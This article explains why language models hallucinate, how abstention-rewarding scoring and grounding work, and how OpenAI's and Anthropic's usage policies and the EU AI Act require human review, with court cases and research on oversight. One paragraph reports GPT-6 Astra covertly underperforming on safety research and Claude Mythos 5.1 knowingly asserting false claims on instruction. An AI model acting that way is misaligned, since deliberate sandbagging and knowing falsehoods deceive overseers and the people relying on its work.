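# Human review, grounding and use restrictions for language models in high-stakes work

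## Why language models make errors, and the main safeguards

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. A developer, a company that trains such a model and supplies it to others, fits the program to a very large body of existing writing. The model can then draft a contract or explain a diagnosis in fluent prose, whether or not the content is true. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the basic advice about this in the limitations section of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). It asked for great care with model outputs, particularly where the stakes are high, through measures such as "human review, grounding with additional context, or avoiding high-stakes uses altogether". It added that the exact protocol should match the needs of the application.

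OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top tenth of test takers. In the same paper, it said the model could still be confidently wrong and did not double-check its work where a mistake was likely.

OpenAI did not specify which protocol to use for which application. That decision falls largely to the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses a model for a task and is responsible for the result. It matters most in high-stakes uses, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, rights, money, livelihood or access to services.

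Human review means that a person checks an output and can change or reject it. In prior review, the person checks the output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a drafted prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In retrospective review, the person checks every case or a sample afterwards, and may find an error only after it has caused harm. Grounding means supplying the model with documents or records and requiring it to base its answer on them. In one form of grounding, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection and passes the passages it finds to the model. A use restriction is a rule against using a model for a given task at all, and it can come from a legislature, an employer or a developer's usage policy.

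Grounding aims to reduce the number of errors a model makes, while review reduces how many of those errors go uncaught. A use restriction prevents errors by keeping the model out of certain work, but it also gives up any good the model would have done there. A deployer can combine grounding with review, and many of the hard questions are about what either one adds when the other is already in place.

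### Errors about the world and errors about a document

Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was told to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on the model's risks, calls the first kind open-domain and the second closed-domain. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false claim about the world, made without reference to a particular document. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model told to use only a given text adds something the text does not contain, such as a detail in a summary that is not in the article.

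A closed-domain error can be a true statement. Suppose a model summarises a hospital discharge letter that gives no dose for a drug, and the model adds the usual dose. That dose may be correct, but adding it is still an error because the next doctor will think the hospital wrote it. A faithful summary of an out-of-date letter, on the other hand, contains no closed-domain error but may still harm a patient.

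The distinction matters for choosing a safeguard because grounding turns a question about the world into a task about a document. A reviewer can then check the answer against the document, which is usually much quicker than researching the question. But this check shows only whether the answer matches the document, so someone also has to make sure that the document is the right one.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The exact size of these gains is somewhat uncertain because the tests were internal and OpenAI used GPT-4 itself for part of the closed-domain grading.

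### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give a mathematical account of where hallucinations come from. They open with a demonstration in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

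The explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a developer fits the model to a huge collection of text so that it assigns high probability to similar text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model learns only from the patterns in fluent language. A good model hardly ever misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to software that sorts photographs of pets. Given enough labelled pictures, the software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes however good it became.

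Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement, and marking a given statement as valid or invalid. Writing is in a sense the harder task, since a program that reliably writes valid statements must in effect be rejecting invalid candidates along the way. Any language model can also do the marking. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as invalid otherwise. Then try this on a collection in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The theorem links the results:

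rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong marks) − (valid replies ÷ false replies) − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 false ones, so the ratio is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. Ordinary pretraining drives it towards zero, because if it were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score. So a pretrained model that would mismark 10% of such statements will produce false ones at least about 19% of the time. The bound assumes training text with no errors. Real text has plenty, so the authors expect real error rates to be higher.

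How often a language model gets patternless facts, such as birthdays, wrong depends on how often each fact appears in the training data. Models rarely miss Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Applied to training data, this method gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a problem for professional users, who often ask about obscure facts, such as a little-cited ruling or the dosing of a drug for an uncommon condition.

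Models also make errors for reasons other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. Models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, from questions unlike anything in it, and from problems that no computer could solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

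The explanation so far covers only pretraining, after which developers train their models further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors survive because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while one that admits it doesn't know has no chance. Under this scoring, abstaining (declining to answer because of uncertainty) can never be the best policy, however unsure the model is. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

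OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so a ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. When the newer model did answer, it was right a little under half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini, which makes it a much better choice for anyone who has to rely on the answers.

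This account's claim about pretraining is a theorem, but its claim about grading is a plausible inference from incentives. Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes the work as entirely theoretical in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The work includes no experiment testing whether changing the grading reduces hallucinations.

### A scoring rule for abstention

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers and to announce the charge in advance. Pick a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering. That quantity is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and answering pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure. (At t = 0.75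 the cost is 3. The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

The table gives the expected score from answering, to compare with the 0 points for abstaining.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model is 60% sure | Model is 80% sure | Model is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
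| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can behave well at every level of caution without having to guess which level a test requires. They would add the penalties to the mainstream tests that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect alongside hundreds that reward guessing. Their goal is "behavioural calibration", which means that at any stated threshold, the model answers when it is at least that confident and otherwise abstains.

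They concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does in real use, but the designers of a general test cannot know that harm. A deployer is better placed to estimate it. If a wrong answer does nine times as much damage as a right answer does good, the model should not answer when its confidence is below 90%, and a person or another system should handle the question.

The rule depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D as its confidence. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.007,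 or less than one percentage point, before post-training (the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant) and 0.074 afterwards.

If the seven-point gap runs towards overconfidence, a model that is 90% confident is right only 83% of the time. When a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, that model would break even by its own estimate but lose an average of 0.7 points per answer. The gap was measured on a 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, and the figure does not transfer to current models. The measurements did show that the training that made GPT-4 more truthful also made its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

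### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Many writers have argued that no one can eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite several of them, along with theoretical work from 2024 by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and a later paper by Kalavasis and colleagues. This theoretical work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A simpler argument is that some questions can't be answered from the available information, so no model will ever be right about everything.

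Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will stay below 100% but argue that hallucination is still avoidable. A program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their proof that errors are unavoidable applies only to a model that still matches the distribution of its training text, and further training can move the model away from that distribution. Caution does not require a large model either. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

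The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a model cannot answer every question without ever being wrong. The reply shows that a model can avoid all errors by declining to answer some questions, and a deployer needs to know how many it would decline. A lookup table with a calculator would answer too few to be of use to a hospital. Any model broad enough to be useful will produce some mixture of wrong answers and refusals, but developers can change the mixture.

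Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduce hallucinations, but these tools do not eliminate them. When a search finds nothing conclusive, ordinary grading in training still rewards the model for guessing. Search also doesn't help when the model miscounts letters in the question itself.

### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a benchmark that measures wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The model has no search tool or documents, and is told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. Each question has one short, exact answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one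 decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and a different quantity is wrong. A second language model grades the answers.

The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule above with t set at 0.5, which is lenient for high-stakes use. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should not have answered. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong.

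In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement. The table shows four models' results per 100 questions, some calculated from the published scores.

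| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026, revised test) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 had a much higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, because there were far fewer questions it could not answer correctly. It was also more likely to guess than its predecessor, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes offset each other, so the two models got the same overall score.

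Google's Gemini 4 makes the opposite trade-off. Two versions, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, at 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's figure. But their overall scores are no higher than 64, the third-best score on the list, which implies that they left about a third or more of the questions without a full answer, compared with a tenth for Fable 5.2. Which is better depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score −29, and Gemini 4 would score above zero if it got at least 30% of the questions right. (Neither model was told of such a penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been.) A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes just behind Gemini 4 with a hallucination rate of 8%, which supports OpenAI's point that a model does not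 need to be large to abstain.

OpenAI's comparable figures are for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Fortune (2026) reported from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave Astra a much lower rate, 4.2%, and that the company changed it to 2% within hours. The same edit lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance. The 2% and 51% rates for Astra can both be accurate because they come from different tests, but deployers can't use rates from different tests to compare one company's models with another's.

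Anthropic reports other kinds of test in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly on a multilingual test of facts and said it was unsure on 55.2%. When a question contained a false assumption, the model rejected the assumption 80% of the time. In the card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently while it was in fact unsure.

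These percentages don't measure error rates in ordinary work. The Artificial Analysis questions are deliberately hard and test only memory, so the results are relevant to open-domain errors but are little help in predicting how faithfully a model will summarise a patient's file. Artificial Analysis tests something closer to that in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. Graders check each piece of work against its source documents and give no credit if they find even one material hallucination. Deployers still have to measure the error rate on their own tasks.

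Some failures are not honest mistakes. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a deployer's standing instructions asked for them. Rewarding abstention does not address such cases, because they do not result from uncertainty.

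### Fewer errors and less checking

A lower error rate does not guarantee that fewer errors reach the people affected. OpenAI said of GPT-4 in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. People find a model's answers correct on subjects they know, then trust it on subjects where they could not spot a mistake. The remaining errors are also written more convincingly.

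Switching to a more accurate model can leave more errors in the final output if the reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who expects errors finds 90 of them and misses 10. The deployer then switches to a better model, which gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000. After weeks of seeing almost nothing but correct output, the reviewer reads faster, finds only 8 of the 20 and misses 12. The residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after all safeguards, has risen from 1.0% to 1.2%, even though the new model makes a fifth as many errors. It rose because the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, fell from 90% to 40%.

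OpenAI gave this argument without measurements, and the numbers in the example are invented. A catch rate might not fall that far. If the reviewer had still found half of the 20 errors, the better model would have done no harm. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have rejected it, could test whether real reviewers become this much less careful.

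## Rules that require human review: OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU AI Act

Deployers increasingly have to use human reviewers, whether or not those reviewers stay alert. OpenAI and Anthropic require human review in the policies their customers must follow, and the European Union requires human oversight by law, under the AI Act. What counts as review differs a good deal among the three texts.

### OpenAI: from decisions to actions

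OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The October 2025 edition had the same rule but used "decisions" instead of "actions". The new edition also defines high-stakes actions to include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, including medicine, law, employment, credit, migration and critical infrastructure.

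The change matters because models now carry out tasks as well as give opinions. Suppose a housing charity lets a model fill in and submit tenants' benefit applications. A government office, not the model, decides each application, but a wrong figure could still cost a tenant the money. The charity could have argued that the old wording did not apply to this use, but the new wording requires human review of the submission itself.

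OpenAI's policy does not specify who counts as a reviewer, how closely they must look, or whether they must look before the action takes effect, so a clerk who approves a hundred loan refusals an hour would arguably meet the review requirement.

In October 2025 OpenAI also changed its rule on professional advice to bar the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. The article says some lawyers were therefore wrong to celebrate the rule as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT.

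The current rule instead applies to anyone who makes or supplies an AI tool for other people, and bars personalised advice in licensed fields unless a professional is involved. It also bars suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease is not offering a tool to anyone, so the rule no longer seems to apply to them. A company that sells a tenant-advice chatbot must involve a lawyer, but OpenAI does not define how much involvement is appropriate.

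People with personal accounts face a further restriction, which is stricter in that it has no exception for human review. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid using output about someone in ways that could affect their legal position or material interests, such as decisions about credit, housing and jobs. A manager who pastes applicants' CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and uses the result to choose whom to interview breaks the terms, even if the manager reviews the result carefully.

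### Anthropic: a qualified person with the power to change the output

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more specific. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas. The policy covers recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, which overlap heavily with OpenAI's, and describes each in some detail. Employment, for instance, includes setting a worker's shifts as well as hiring and dismissal. Education includes grading an exam that determines admission, unless the exam is multiple-choice.

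In these areas, Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The deployer must also clearly tell the individual concerned that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Claude or Anthropic.

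Different rules apply when hardware that could injure someone acts on a model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to monitor the equipment and shut it down at any moment. If the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the equipment must halt or stay in a safe condition by itself. Limits on quantities such as speed, temperature and dose must be built into the equipment or a separate controller that does not depend on the model. If a model adjusting a drug pump hallucinates a tenfold dose, the pump's own controller caps it, even if the person watching has stopped paying attention.

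Several exemptions narrow the review requirement, and the most important covers decisions that wholly favour the individual. Where the law allows, a deployer needs no prior review to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

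For example, an insurer's model might assess 1,000 claims and recommend paying 800 in full, paying 150 in part and refusing 50. (The numbers are invented.) The insurer can pay the 800 at once, but a qualified person has to examine the other 200, where a mistake could hurt the claimant. Staff can spend five times as long on each of those 200 as they could if they reviewed all 1,000. Mistaken payments carry little risk for claimants, and their cost falls mainly on the insurer, which has chosen to accept it.

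The reasoning fits public benefits less well. If an agency grants a benefit by mistake and later demands the money back, the recipient may already have spent it. Loan approvals are not on the list of exemptions, which makes sense because an approval can harm a borrower who can't afford the repayments.

Another exemption covers internal drafting, research and summarising that does not amount to the final recommendation. The high-risk requirements therefore do not apply when a caseworker has a model summarise an applicant's file and then makes the decision unaided. But an error in the summary, such as a missed appointment that is not in the file, could determine the decision as much as a bad recommendation would.

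Anthropic's high-risk requirements cover more uses than they did a year ago. *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A firm that used Claude to rank job applicants for its own recruiters could have argued that the requirements didn't apply because no consumer saw the output. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and Anthropic lists ranking candidates as one.

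In criminal justice, Anthropic does not accept human review as a sufficient safeguard. Its policy forbids using its models to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone, or to grant or revoke early release. Since the ban covers suggestions, a judge who asked Claude to propose a sentence would break the policy even if the judge then imposed a different one. Courts may still use the models for legal research. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers, so the ban may not apply to some of them. OpenAI instead requires its own review and approval of law enforcement uses.

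### The EU AI Act: the ability to override

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as employment decisions, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. For both groups, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

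Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer (2026) summarises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read the output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and shut the system down. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must generally also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

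Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them.

Outside the biometric case, these articles require that someone be able to step in, but not that a person check every output. This is less than Anthropic asks for in its eleven areas. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that this ability is hard to verify. An inspector can confirm that a deployer appointed and trained an overseer, but not that the overseer would notice an error. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't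 overturn the output in practice.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Bauer writes that until then, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a promised human fallback is real.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
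| Trigger | Automated step that materially affects a person in a sensitive area | Recommendation about an individual in eleven areas, or control of hazardous equipment | System in a high-risk class |
| Who reviews | Not defined | Person with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | People with competence, training and authority |
| Timing | Not defined | Before the advice or decision takes effect | Overseer must be able to intervene |
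| Notice to the person affected | Not part of the review rule | Required | Required for Annex III decisions |
| Start date | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### The developers' reasons, and who bears the loss

In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI (2023) attributed incorrect output to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" and told users they "should" evaluate the accuracy of output. The current consumer terms repeat the phrase, but users now "must" evaluate accuracy before using or sharing output, with human review as appropriate.

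OpenAI justifies its rule on high-stakes actions with the principle that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives and communities. Anthropic gave a more practical reason when it introduced its high-risk requirements in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), explaining that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and call for specialised expertise.

The terms also limit what a developer owes when something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, people use output at their "sole risk", and the company caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output and for every use of it.

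Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended its rules to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel agreed, but said the wording might not hold up as a defence. Roberts also said that OpenAI might countersue a user who had broken the terms. He expected the policy to hurt mostly people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice.

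The criticism is stronger when the user is a member of the public than when it is an institution such as a hospital. A hospital chooses which tasks to give a model and can pay someone qualified to check the results, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for checking them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a chest pain at night usually lacks the expertise to evaluate the answer, which is why they asked. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar case. The pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led to a delay in seeking care, which ended in a massive pulmonary embolism.

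European law will soon make it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability for physical injuries. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and bars manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract. Bauer notes that it also lets courts presume a product was defective in some cases where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

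### Court rulings on warnings

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them. Someone falsely accused of a crime in a model's output may never have used the model, and several courts have considered whether a warning to the reader protects the developer from that person's legal claims.

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it defend a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The output falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fabricated information, and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court ruled that the output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position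 would not have taken it as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it.

The court gave two other reasons, each sufficient by itself. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted that he suffered no actual damage. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this would make a developer liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. It also gave OpenAI credit for trying to reduce errors and warn users about them.

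In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about when developers might be liable. But he observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this type have no future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will keep defeating such claims, because as models become more accurate and people trust them more, it gets harder to argue that a reasonable user would not believe them.

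A Munich court took nearly the opposite view of warnings in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources. The court rejected this because readers could understand the overview by itself, nothing in it hinted that it might be unreliable, and being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse the party that made it. The judges added that the feature would be worth much less if people generally regarded it as unreliable.

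Google also relied on the label marking the overviews as AI-generated. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, since German law does not excuse a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google can appeal.

The two courts applied different law and also considered different readers. The reader in the Georgia case was one experienced journalist who did not believe what he read, whereas the Munich court considered an ordinary person skimming a search page. *Walters* is therefore little help to a developer in a case where readers did believe the output.

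*Starbuck v. Google LLC* may become such a case. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's models falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and that at least one person came to believe something false about him as a result. Google pointed to a disclaimer, but the Delaware judge noted that Starbuck's complaint did not discuss one and refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026). The judge had to accept the complaint's factual allegations at that stage, so the ruling does not settle how much the disclaimer protects Google.

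### Whether disclaimers change what people do

Experiments give some support to both courts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 study by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, compared three ways of discouraging blind trust, one of them a disclaimer. Its 400 participants answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. The interventions made people less likely to follow wrong advice but generally no better at judging when to rely on the model, because added caution can also lead people to reject good advice.

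A warning tied to the particular answer seems to work better. In another 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. A standing notice at the bottom of the screen cannot help in this way because it stays the same whether the model is right or wrong.

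Even users who follow Google's advice to check an AI Overview may be unable to verify the answer from its linked sources. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that the linked sources failed to support 56% of the overviews' correct answers. The Decoder also reports that users almost never click on the sources.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green's 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful". According to Green, all of them relied on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

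Green first claims that the evidence shows people often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, because they are poor at telling the two apart. Green also claims that oversight rules therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that wants to use such an algorithm can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to catch the error. On this view, a useless oversight rule does harm, because it leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

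Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen of Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online participants estimated the risk that criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its accuracy. The score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

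In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 members of the public, Green and Chen found that a risk score can change how people weigh risk as well as how they estimate it. In a simulation of government loans, participants who saw the score became more reluctant to take risks, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In a pretrial simulation, a similar shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Reviewers affected this way would have no reason to override the score, since they would not know their priorities had changed.

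None of these participants were officials, and they worked from short case descriptions. Studies closer to real public work are more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. A technical fault had made the screening tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also check the score against information from the call.

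Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in 2023 on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations, which the researchers thought had made officials more careful.

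Together, these studies suggest that people's ability to oversee an algorithm depends on the task and on what they know apart from the algorithm's output. They don't support a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Much of Green's criticism still stands, because a rule that merely requires a reviewer doesn't establish that the reviewer can do the task. The experiments also concerned numerical scores, so they don't show how reviewers would cope when a language model gives a persuasive written argument for its recommendation.

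Green's article proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight," which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. The first stage could easily apply to private deployers. An insurer would have to measure how many of a model's wrong refusals its qualified staff caught before it let them review refusals, which Anthropic's policy does not require.

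### Specifying oversight more precisely

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but want to improve oversight rather than reduce its role. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by 20 researchers in fields from computer science to law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that oversight fails easily. They warn that poor designs create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They blame rules and organisations for rarely specifying what oversight should consist of.

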